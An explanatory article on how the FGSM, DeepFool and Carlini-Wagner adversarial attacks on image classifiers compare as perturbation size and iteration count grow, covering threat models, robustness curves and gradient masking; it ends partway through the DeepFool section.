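# How the FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks compare as perturbation size and iteration count grow

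## Adversarial examples and what it means for an attack to be strong

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. The best-known cases involve neural networks that classify images. A network that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel it after a faint pattern is added, even though a person sees no difference. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in 2013, and researchers have since published many procedures for producing such inputs, known as attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 attack implementations from public software libraries and the original code.

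The fast gradient sign method (FGSM, 2014), DeepFool (2015) and the Carlini-Wagner attack (2016) are early attacks that remain common reference points. Researchers run them to measure how easily a classifier fails, to make training data for more robust classifiers, and to test detectors of adversarial inputs. Papers often describe one attack as stronger than another, or say that an attack gets stronger as some setting increases. "Stronger" can mean several different things, and raising a setting can increase one of them without changing the others.

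### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel of a greyscale picture and three for each pixel of a colour one. Each number runs from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. Ordinary image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the smallest change they can record is 1/255, or about 0.004, on the 0 to 1 scale.

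The network turns this list into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. A final function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class i = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all classes j

Suppose a network gives an image the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for ship. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. The class with the largest logit always gets the largest probability, and the network outputs that class as its label.

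The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. If the top two logits are 5 for cat and 3 for dog, the margin is 5 − 3 = 2 when the image shows a cat and 3 − 5 = −2 when it shows a dog. A negative margin means the image is misclassified. Images whose top two logits are equal form the decision boundary, a surface that divides the space of all possible images into regions with different labels. Every adversarial example lies on the other side of this boundary from the original image.

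With two classes, a logit margin of 2 gives the true class a probability of 0.88, and a margin of 10 gives it 0.99995. Larger margins barely change the probability. An attack that uses only the probabilities can therefore fail to find a useful direction on a very confident network, and at least one celebrated defence turned out to rely on little more than this effect.

An attack uses the gradient to choose the direction in which to change an image. Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. An algorithm called backpropagation computes how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight. An attack keeps the weights fixed and runs the same calculation for the pixels, which gives one number per pixel value. The number is positive if brightening that pixel would raise the loss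 and negative if it would lower it, and its size is the rate of change. Together, these numbers are the gradient with respect to the input. An attack can also compute this gradient for a logit, or for a difference between two logits. The gradient describes the network's response only close to the image. The network may respond quite differently farther along the same straight line, so one large step and many small ones can end in very different places.

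### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

A claim that a classifier is robust means little unless it specifies the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model that states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

All three attacks assume white-box access, which means the attacker has the complete network, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. Real attackers often have less access, but Carlini and colleagues recommend the assumption because of an old security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A classifier that withstands white-box attackers also withstands those who know less, but the reverse does not hold.

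An attack may be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. FGSM and Carlini-Wagner come in both versions, while DeepFool is untargeted only. The choice of target has a large effect on the size of the perturbation needed. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested the same attack on the same network using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The mean perturbation was 1.36 for the easiest wrong digit for each image, 1.76 for a wrong digit drawn at random and 2.60 for the hardest, nearly twice that for the easiest.

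Those figures are L2 norms of the perturbation, which is the difference between the adversarial example and the original input. The L2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, regardless of how many others changed. Changing four pixel values by 0.1 each gives an L2 norm of 0.2 and an L-infinity norm of 0.1, while changing one pixel value by 0.2 gives 0.2 in both norms. The threat model limits the attacker's capabilities by setting epsilon, the largest perturbation size allowed, which has no meaning until the norm is fixed.

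Perturbation size also means little without the dataset. People can often still read an MNIST digit after noise of 0.3 in L-infinity, according to Carlini and colleagues, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At 0.5 the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. Carlini and Wagner concede that neither norm faithfully measures what people notice. Researchers use them because they are exact, and because a classifier that fails under such a narrow threat model will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

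### Two different problems

FGSM, introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), moves every pixel value by epsilon in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest decision boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the network's predicted label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack runs many steps of gradient descent on a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty for failing to reach the wrong class.

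FGSM addresses a different problem from the other two. It is a fixed-budget attack, one that tries to do the most damage within a given epsilon:

maximise the loss at (image + perturbation), subject to size of perturbation ≤ epsilon

DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds:

minimise the size of the perturbation, subject to (image + perturbation) getting a wrong label

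The second formula is the untargeted form; a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, make the same distinction but call the perturbations "constrained" and "optimized". Cinà and colleagues treat both problems as ways of resolving one trade-off, since a more confident mistake generally requires a larger perturbation. A fixed-budget attack tries to make the mistake as confident as possible within a size limit, while a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the label wrong.

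This makes their raw outputs hard to compare. FGSM with an epsilon of 0.1 returns an image about 0.1 away from the original (slightly less where a pixel value is clipped at 0 or 1), even if a change of 0.01 would have been enough. DeepFool returns an image just past the decision boundary, with a margin barely below zero. The network may have much higher confidence in its wrong answer on the FGSM image, but that isn't evidence of which method searches better.

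### Four meanings of "stronger"

An attack may be stronger simply because it is allowed a larger perturbation. An attacker with an epsilon of 8/255 can use every perturbation allowed at 4/255, as well as larger ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat a success rate that falls as epsilon grows as a sign of a faulty attack. Plain FGSM's success rate can fall this way even when the code is correct, because FGSM tries only one perturbation, at full size. As epsilon rises, the perturbed image moves farther from the original along a line, and it can pass through a region where it would be misclassified and out the other side. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that on some datasets FGSM could not get every image misclassified even at very large epsilon.

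An attack can also be stronger in the sense that it succeeds more often at the same perturbation size. Dong and colleagues found that, at an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255, FGSM reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 21.6%, while DeepFool reduced it to 0%. DeepFool was also stronger when measured by distance, needing a median perturbation of 0.003 compared with 0.005 for FGSM. This sense of strength matters most for judging an attack as a search method, because only the search differs.

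An attack is strong in the sense of confidence when its adversarial examples land far past the decision boundary. The margin measures this directly, and the probability of the wrong class measures it more roughly. Confidence can be lower even when the success rate is higher. When Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on MNIST with an epsilon of 0.25, a simple one-layer classifier got 99.9% of the images wrong with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper network got only 89.4% wrong, but with an average confidence of 97.6%. Carlini and Wagner deliberately sought high confidence because they wanted adversarial examples that would transfer to a model other than the one they were made for.

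Finally, strength can mean the amount of computation an attack uses. Dong and colleagues define "attack strength" as the number of iterations or queries, and plot accuracy against it with epsilon held constant. Counting iterations makes attacks that do a lot of work in each iteration look more efficient than they are. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) count queries instead, where one query is one forward or one backward pass through the attacked model. FGSM needs two queries. To compare versions of their attack, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of one constant with 10,000 gradient steps for each, or about 400,000 queries per image.

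The permitted perturbation size, epsilon, is part of the threat model, so changing it changes which robustness is being measured. The amount of computation usually is not, because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. Extra steps usually give a better estimate of robustness under the same threat model.

The settings of the three attacks act on these four quantities as follows.

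| Setting | Attack | What it changes directly | What tends to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | FGSM | Permitted size, all of which FGSM uses | More misclassifications, though not always |
| Overshoot | DeepFool | Length of the final perturbation, by 2% at the original setting of 0.02 | The image crosses the boundary instead of stopping on it; hardly any gain in confidence |
| Trade-off constant c | Carlini-Wagner | Weight of misclassification relative to size | Failures if c is too low, needlessly large perturbations if it is too high |
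| Confidence parameter kappa | Carlini-Wagner | Lead, in logits, that the attack seeks for the wrong class | Larger perturbations |
| Number of steps | DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner | Computation | For Carlini-Wagner, smaller perturbations until the search settles; for DeepFool, nothing once the label has changed |

Of the attacks' parameters, only epsilon is a limit set by the threat model, and only FGSM has it as a setting. Raising kappa makes the Carlini-Wagner attack produce examples that are misclassified with higher confidence but lie farther from the original input, so a drop in successes within a fixed epsilon does not indicate a defect in the attack.

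### Success rate and the robustness curve

The success rate of an attack is the share of images for which it finds an adversarial example within epsilon, but papers differ on which images they count. If a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly before an untargeted attack and 400 after it, Dong and colleagues divide by the 800 images that were labeled correctly before the attack, which gives a success rate of 50%. Cinà and colleagues divide by all 1,000 and count the 200 images that were already wrong as successes with perturbations of size zero, which gives a success rate of 60%. They define accuracy under attack as one minus this rate. Accuracy under attack avoids the ambiguity because it is 40% whichever way the success rate is calculated.

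A single accuracy at a single epsilon still hides a great deal. The robustness curve gives the whole picture: it plots the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack against epsilon. Write d for the size of the smallest successful perturbation that the attack found for an image. Then

accuracy at epsilon = share of images with d > epsilon

A minimum-norm attack gives one distance d per image, so running it once over the test set gives the entire curve of accuracy against epsilon. Suppose a classifier labels five images correctly, and the attack's smallest successful distances are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2. At epsilon 0.5 the attack succeeds on the first three images, so accuracy is 40%. The same count at other values of epsilon gives the rest of the curve. Accuracy is 100% below 0.2, then drops to 80% at 0.2, 60% at 0.3, 40% at 0.5, 20% at 0.8 and zero at 1.2. The common summary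 figures also come from these distances. The median is 0.5, and the mean is 0.6, which is also the area under the curve.

A fixed-budget attack tests only one epsilon, so drawing the curve requires either repeating the attack at every epsilon of interest or searching for the smallest epsilon that works on each image. Cinà and colleagues use the search, with ten runs per image. They double epsilon after a failure and halve it after a success until they have one of each, then keep splitting the interval between them. This turns a fixed-budget attack into a rough minimum-norm one, so FGSM can be plotted on the same axes as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The search assumes that an attack that works at one epsilon also works at every larger one. This is not guaranteed for FGSM, so the search can settle on a distance larger than the smallest one that would have worked.

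Measuring accuracy across a range of epsilons is worthwhile because two models' curves can cross, in which case the choice of a single epsilon determines which model looks more robust. Dong and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks that had been through adversarial training, which means learning from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. The network trained by a method called TRADES had the higher accuracy at an L-infinity epsilon of 0.05 but the lower accuracy at 0.15. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models at a range of L2 epsilons, 17 of them moved by at least five places.

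### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A successful attack proves that a perturbation of that size fools the classifier, but a failed attack may mean either that no such perturbation exists or that the search missed it. The distance d that an attack finds is therefore at least as large as the true smallest distance, and a measured robustness curve lies on or above the true one.

If a better attack on the same five images finds a perturbation of 0.45 for the one that had needed 0.8, accuracy at epsilon 0.5 falls from 40% to 20%, even though the classifier is unchanged. The original 40% was only an upper bound on the classifier's robustness.

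A lower bound on a network's robustness requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation below some size can change the label. Carlini and Wagner described two approaches, proving a lower bound and using attacks to find an upper bound, and chose attacks because proofs were much harder to carry out. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues still judged such proofs often infeasible even for networks of modest size, and noted that a proof applies only to the specific images checked. Most published robustness figures are therefore upper bounds, and their value depends on how hard researchers tried to find smaller perturbations that change the label.

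Testing with weak attacks can greatly overstate a network's robustness, as happened with defensive distillation. This method trains one network, then trains a second of the same shape on the first one's softened probabilities. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner traced the failures to the softmax. Distillation had made the logits so large that their absolute values added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. Margins that large push the winning probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, which left several of the older attacks without a usable gradient. The new attack took its gradient from the logits and succeeded on every image. Distillation did raise the mean L2 perturbation for a randomly chosen target class on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60, but a perturbation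 of 0.60 is still invisible in most photographs, so the network was far from the near-immunity that the earlier figure suggested. Researchers use the term gradient masking for cases like this, where a model's gradients mislead attacks although adversarial examples still exist nearby.

Some checks can detect the weakest attacks. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of iterations, which should leave the success rate unchanged if the search has converged, and removing the limit on perturbation size, which should bring the success rate to 100%. They also advise running several dissimilar attacks and scoring each image by whichever attack did best on it. An attack can pass all of these checks and still miss the smallest perturbation.

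If an attack keeps the best result it has found so far, more searching can lower a measured curve but never raise it. Scionis and colleagues draw a practical rule from this. If an attack that uses little computation already puts a new model's curve below the curve that a more computationally intensive attack produced for an established model, the tester can reject the new model and skip the remaining queries. The rule is a sound way to save computation, but it doesn't prove that the established model is more robust, because that model's curve is also only an upper bound, and a better attack might bring it below the new model's.

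## FGSM: accuracy as the perturbation size grows

FGSM is the only one of the three attacks with epsilon as a setting, so we can raise epsilon directly and measure the classifier's accuracy. On a one-layer model, accuracy falls steadily to zero, but on a deep network it often drops steeply at a tiny epsilon and then barely changes, and on some networks it rises again. Both patterns result from how FGSM chooses the direction of the perturbation.

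### One step from a linear approximation

For a small perturbation, the gradient gives a good estimate of the new loss:

loss at (image + perturbation) ≈ loss at image + sum over all pixel values of (gradient × change)

FGSM makes the right-hand side as large as possible while keeping every change between −epsilon and +epsilon. No pixel's term in the sum depends on any other pixel, so the attack can treat each one on its own. Where the gradient is positive, the best change is +epsilon, and where it is negative, the best change is −epsilon. That gives the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues published:

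perturbation = epsilon × sign(gradient)

If three pixels have gradients of 0.5, −2 and 0.1, and epsilon is 0.1, FGSM changes them by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. The predicted rise in the loss, using the linear approximation, is 0.1 × (0.5 + 2 + 0.1) = 0.26. The third pixel contributes only 0.01 of this and the second contributes 0.2, yet FGSM moves both by the same amount. It does this because the L-infinity norm is the size of the largest change, so once one pixel has moved by epsilon, moving the others just as far doesn't increase the norm.

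Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, list how the solution to the same linear problem changes under other norms. With a limit on the L2 norm, the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient, so influential pixels change more. With a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, the best perturbation changes only the pixel with the largest gradient.

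FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, to set the direction of the perturbation. Epsilon only scales the perturbation, so raising it moves the image farther along the same straight line, except that pixels stop changing once they reach 0 or 1.

### Why many small changes add up

Suppose a classifier's score is linear, meaning that it multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. The perturbation that raises the score most moves each pixel by epsilon in the direction of its weight's sign. Each pixel then contributes epsilon times the absolute value of its weight, and the total is

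change in score = epsilon × (sum of the absolute weights) = epsilon × m × n

where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of pixel values. The sum of the absolute weights is known as their L1 norm. The size of the perturbation in L-infinity is epsilon however many pixels there are, while its effect grows in proportion to n. Goodfellow and colleagues saw in this the basic reason why adversarial examples exist.

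With an average weight of 0.1 and an epsilon of 0.01, the score changes by about 0.8 for an MNIST digit (784 pixels), by about 3 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) and by about 150 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 values). Random noise of the same size does far less, because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight had the same absolute value, noise that moved each CIFAR-10 value up or down by 0.01 at random would typically change the score by about 0.06, roughly a fiftieth as much. (The comparison across image sizes assumes that the average weight stays the same. A model with more inputs might well learn smaller weights, so this is an argument about what can happen in high dimensions and not a measurement.)

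For logistic regression with two classes, which turns one linear score into a probability, FGSM reduces the margin by epsilon times the L1 norm of the weights, the most that any perturbation within epsilon can. If that norm is 40, an image with a margin of 6 is misclassified at every epsilon above 0.15. Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM to a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at an epsilon of 0.25.

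With more than two classes, one perturbation usually can't work equally well against every class's weights, so FGSM may no longer be the best attack. But the loss of a one-layer model is convex in the input, so a step that starts by raising the loss keeps raising it as the step gets longer. Korotkova and Katrutsa measured the accuracy of a one-layer classifier on MNIST as epsilon grew. Accuracy fell from 92.7% on clean images to 85.6% at an epsilon of 0.01, 16.6% at 0.05, 0.4% at 0.1 and zero at 0.5.

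### The 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are linear enough for the same argument to apply. Designers favour nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train. One example is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If deep networks are close enough to linear, an attack that was designed for linear models and needs little computation should also work on them. These results from the 2014 paper show that it did.

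| Model | Images | Epsilon | Error rate | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |

A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. An RBF (radial basis function) network is far from linear, since each of its units responds only to inputs near one stored point. The attack fooled the RBF network less often than the maxout network, and the RBF network's wrong answers had almost no confidence. The CIFAR-10 epsilon of 0.1 applies to preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the 0 to 1 pixel scale.

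The models' mistakes also fit the linear account. Goodfellow and colleagues tested two other models on adversarial examples made for the maxout network. When the maxout network and the one-layer classifier were both wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%.

Each row of the table gives the error at only one epsilon. To see what happens between those values, Goodfellow and colleagues moved a single image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and plotted all ten logits of a maxout network against epsilon. The logits were piecewise linear, as expected for a maxout network, which consists of piecewise linear parts. Once the wrong label appeared, it held over a wide range of epsilon, and the logits grew more extreme. They concluded that adversarial examples fill broad, continuous regions and that, given the right direction, "almost any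 sufficiently large value" of epsilon will produce one. The plot covered only one image and one network, and later measurements on larger networks gave different results.

### Why accuracy levels off

A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as none of its units switches between passing its input and outputting zero. *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proves that FGSM raises the loss of such a network if epsilon is too small to switch any unit. The guarantee doesn't hold for larger epsilon, because each switch changes the gradient while FGSM still uses the direction that was best at the original input.

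Suppose an image has a margin of 2, which falls by 3 for every 0.1 of epsilon. At an epsilon of 0.1 the margin is −1. Several of the network's units then switch on or off, and the margin rises by 2 for every further 0.1. The network mislabels this image when epsilon is between about 0.07 and 0.15, and labels it correctly again at 0.2. In a test set of thousands of images, each increase in epsilon makes the network mislabel some images and label others correctly again, so accuracy can stay almost level while the perturbation doubles.

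Accuracy showed a similar plateau on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM on all 50,000 validation images against Inception v3, a leading network of the time, with epsilons from 2 to 128 on the 0 to 255 scale. Even the smallest epsilons roughly halved the network's accuracy. It then stayed at about the same level up to an epsilon of 32 and declined slowly to almost zero at 128.

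*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by the same three researchers, reports that FGSM produced an error rate of about 63 to 69% for epsilons from 2 to 32. The researchers also tested an ordinary network partway through training. Its accuracy was 76.8% on clean images and, under FGSM, 40.7% at an epsilon of 2, 39.0% at 4, 37.9% at 8 and 36.7% at 16. Accuracy therefore fell by 36 percentage points between clean images and an epsilon of 2, but by only 4 more between 2 and 16.

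They also tried a targeted version, which steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. It reduced another ordinary network's accuracy to 30.8% at an epsilon of 2, 27.2% at both 4 and 8, and 29.5% at 16, so the attack was less effective at 16 than at 4 or 8.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, also found that the success rate of ordinary untargeted FGSM fell at large epsilons. They attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 correctly labelled images, with epsilons from 1 to 40. FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of the images at an epsilon of 16, while versions that took many small steps soon reached 100% as epsilon grew. Adversarial examples therefore existed within those epsilons for essentially every image, but FGSM's single step missed many of them. The DeepFool paper notes the same limitation on other datasets, where even a very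 large epsilon leaves some images correctly labelled.

*Foolbox* (2017), a software library of attacks, partly fixes this problem with a version of FGSM that computes the gradient only once and then searches along the line for the smallest epsilon that changes the label. For the image in the example above, that search should return about 0.07. The attack then counts as successful at every larger epsilon, so a robustness curve drawn this way cannot rise. It can still level off, because for some images the model labels every point on the line correctly.

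### How straight is the path?

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear explanation directly. They developed an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line crosses from one linear piece of a network to the next, and applied it to lines from a test image to an FGSM version that the network labelled differently. Under the strict form of the linear explanation, both ends would lie on the same piece, but the lines crossed many pieces. In one comparison, the FGSM direction had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a random direction in the same ordinarily trained networks.

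Counting pieces is a strict test, because neighbouring pieces may have nearly the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur accepted that the linear explanation needs only a roughly constant gradient, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients farther along the line. The average error was more than 250%. They concluded that they had falsified the assumption behind the explanation.

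After these measurements, "nearly straight" looks like the wrong description of the path. But FGSM doesn't need a nearly straight path to succeed. The experiment included only FGSM images that had received a new label. Thousands of individual gradient entries can change a great deal while their combined effect along the line still lowers the margin, at least for a while. The measurements therefore explain the plateau better than they explain why FGSM works at all.

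The same paper reports that moving the same distance crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained to resist attacks than in ordinary ones. This is hard to reconcile with the view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, since the more robust networks were closer to linear.

### Accuracy curves from 2025 and 2026

Korotkova and Katrutsa ran FGSM on two CIFAR-10 classifiers: ResNet-56, a convolutional network with 0.86 million parameters, and an 86-million-parameter vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

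| Model | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 94.4% | 50.7% | 41.5% | 32.6% | 20.9% |
| Vision transformer | 97.3% | 22.6% | 16.0% | 13.2% | 12.7% |

Accuracy falls by far the most at the first step for both models, as it did for Inception v3. The vision transformer's accuracy then levels off just above 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes, so it has little further to fall. ResNet-56's accuracy keeps falling by about 10 points each time epsilon doubles. The vision transformer is more accurate on clean images but more fragile under attack. This may be because it takes in 150,528 values per image, compared with 3,072 for ResNet-56, and the linear argument predicts more damage from the same epsilon when there are more inputs. That is only a guess, because the two models differ in many other ways.

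After adversarial training, a network's accuracy under FGSM can fall more smoothly as epsilon grows, or it can rise at some sizes. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast methods of adversarial training, reports FGSM results for several versions of one CIFAR-10 network. The version trained on plain FGSM examples had an accuracy under FGSM of 38.2% at 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255, 58.1% at 9/255 and 41.2% at 17/255. Its real accuracy at 5/255 can't exceed 38.2%, because an attacker allowed 5/255 can also use the 3/255 perturbations, so the 91.3% figure overstates its robustness. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated smaller steps within the same epsilon, its accuracy at 5/255 was close to zero.

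Another version was trained with each FGSM step starting from a random nearby point. Its accuracy under FGSM fell as epsilon grew, as it should, from 72.5% at 3/255 to 64.8% at 5/255, 49.3% at 9/255 and 30.2% at 17/255. Even for this version, FGSM became less reliable as epsilon rose. Accuracy under PGD was only 0.7 points lower than under FGSM at 3/255, but 19.5 points lower at 17/255.

*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) describes the same tendency in vision transformers fine-tuned on adversarial examples. At small epsilons, the FGSM and PGD perturbations pointed in similar directions. The gap between the two methods became a problem only at large epsilons, such as 24 or 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, where FGSM's single long step estimates the best perturbation less accurately than PGD's several short steps. For a smoothly behaving network, FGSM therefore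 gives a fair estimate of robustness at small epsilons but a poor one at large epsilons.

### How large an epsilon makes sense

An adversarial example must differ only slightly from the original image, so the term stops applying when epsilon is too large. On ImageNet, this happens well before FGSM brings accuracy to zero. At an epsilon of 128, half the full pixel range, people could not recognise the images either, so the last part of the decline reflects the destruction of the image. Kurakin and colleagues kept the rest of their experiments to an epsilon of 16 or less, where people see the perturbation as faint noise if they notice it at all.

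*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which covers attacks on classifiers that read marks on ballots, puts the visibility thresholds slightly lower. Perturbations were imperceptible up to 8/255, noticeable from 16/255 and easy to detect at 32/255. These perturbations came from a many-step attack, under which one network's accuracy was zero at 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255, so a rebound at extreme sizes isn't unique to FGSM.

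MNIST tolerates much larger perturbations because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank paper, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues justified their epsilon of 0.25. Current practice still treats MNIST differently. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) plots its FGSM curves for epsilons from 0 to 0.4 on MNIST, but only from 0 to 0.067 (17/255) on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The two right-hand columns of the table above, at 32/255 and 64/255, exceed the smaller range. The *larger* of the two is about 0.25, and Carlini and colleagues judged most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable at 0.2.

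Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found no general rule for choosing epsilon, so they used the smallest value at which FGSM fooled 90% of the images. Epsilon then depends on the network being tested, which is reasonable for estimating distances but useless for comparing accuracies, since every network ends up at about 10% accuracy.

Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, chose epsilon by eye. An epsilon of 0.2 gave misclassification rates of 52% and 69% on two datasets of faces, one of animals and one of people, while 0.01 gave 98% on photographs of cats and dogs. On MNIST, where they accepted a slightly visible change, 0.2 gave only 34%. Their description leaves some doubt about whether the attack took one step or several, and 0.2 is about 51/255, well above the level that was easy to detect on ballots. Still, the results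 show that the effect of a given epsilon depends heavily on the dataset and model. The attack also sometimes made the network more confident in its original answer, which they attributed to uninformative gradients.

### Transfer to another model

The plateau applies to the source network, the one whose gradient was used to make the adversarial examples. When an attacker uses those examples against a different network, a larger epsilon continues to increase the number that succeed. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, raising epsilon from 8 to 16 increased the number of images that fooled the source network by less than 1%, but increased the number that also fooled a second network by more than 20%.

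FGSM also transferred better than attacks that took many steps. At an epsilon of 16, 56% of the FGSM examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3 also fooled a separately trained copy, compared with 46% for a basic iterative version of FGSM. The usual explanation is that many small steps exploit quirks of the source network, while a single step follows a direction that also works against other models.

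Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, report a similar result outside image recognition. Their target was a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, which labelled program files as malicious or harmless from 30 numerical features. A random forest has no usable gradient, so they trained a small neural network to imitate its labels and attacked that instead. FGSM had the higher success rate against the forest at all eight epsilons. (Epsilon here is in standard deviations of each feature, so the values don't correspond to those for images.)

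| Epsilon | FGSM success rate | PGD success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% |
| 0.02 | 23.2% | 19.7% |
| 0.03 | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% |
| 0.075 | 38.9% | 32.5% |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 36.2% |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% |

FGSM's lead over PGD ranges from 3 to 9 percentage points, and FGSM's rate stops rising between epsilon values of 0.15 and 0.20. The rates count every wrong label, including those on the roughly 12% of files that the forest got wrong before any attack. At the same epsilon, PGD's perturbations were about a fifth smaller in L2, so some of FGSM's lead may come from making larger changes overall. Alevcan and colleagues altered only the lists of features, without turning them back into working programs.

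FGSM also doesn't transfer better than every iterative attack. Dong, Liao and colleagues made adversarial examples on Inception v3 and tested them on Inception v4. FGSM succeeded on 28.2% of images and the plain iterative version on 22.8%, but their own iterative attack, which averages the gradient over successive steps to keep its direction steady, succeeded on 48.8%.

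## DeepFool: the smallest step across the decision boundary

FGSM takes the perturbation size, epsilon, as an input and computes only the direction. DeepFool computes both the direction and the length from the classifier's logits and gradients, so the length is an estimate of the image's distance from the decision boundary. This estimate is exact for a linear classifier but can be several times too large for a deep network.

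### The nearest point on a flat boundary

A linear classifier with two classes gives an image x the score f(x) = w · x + b. Here w holds one weight per pixel value, and w · x is the sum of each pixel value times its weight. The sign of the score decides the label, so the decision boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0.

A perturbation r that reaches the boundary has to change the score by exactly −f(x), which means w · r = −f(x). Among all perturbations of a given L2 norm, those that point along w (or directly against it) change the score most. The shortest route to the boundary therefore runs along w, perpendicular to the boundary:

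distance = |f(x)| / (L2 norm of w)

r = −f(x) × w / (L2 norm of w)²

Suppose a linear classifier gives an image's two pixels weights of 3 and 4, and the image's score is 2. The L2 norm of the weights is 5, so the distance to the decision boundary is 2/5 = 0.4. The perturbation is −2 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.24, −0.32). It changes the score by 3 × (−0.24) + 4 × (−0.32) = −2, which brings the score to 0, the boundary.

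### Repeating the step on a curved boundary

A deep network's score is not linear, so DeepFool uses a linear approximation at the current image, with the gradient in place of w. It steps to the point where the approximation reaches zero, computes a new score and gradient there, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that with two classes this is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

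A toy classifier with a single input x and the score x² − 1 has its boundary at x = 1. From x = 3, DeepFool steps to 1.67, then 1.13, then 1.008, getting ever closer to the boundary without crossing it. From x = 0.5, its first step leads to 1.25, across the boundary. It stops there with a perturbation of 0.75, although a perturbation just over 0.5 would have been enough.

### Many classes

With more than two classes, the image's class has a boundary with each of the others, and DeepFool moves the image toward the boundary that seems nearest. Each iteration goes as follows.

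1. Compute every logit, and the gradient of every logit, at the current image.
2. For each other class, subtract the original label's logit from that class's logit, and do the same with the gradients. This gives a logit gap and a gradient difference.
3. Divide the size of the gap by the L2 norm of the gradient difference. The result is the estimated distance to that class's boundary.
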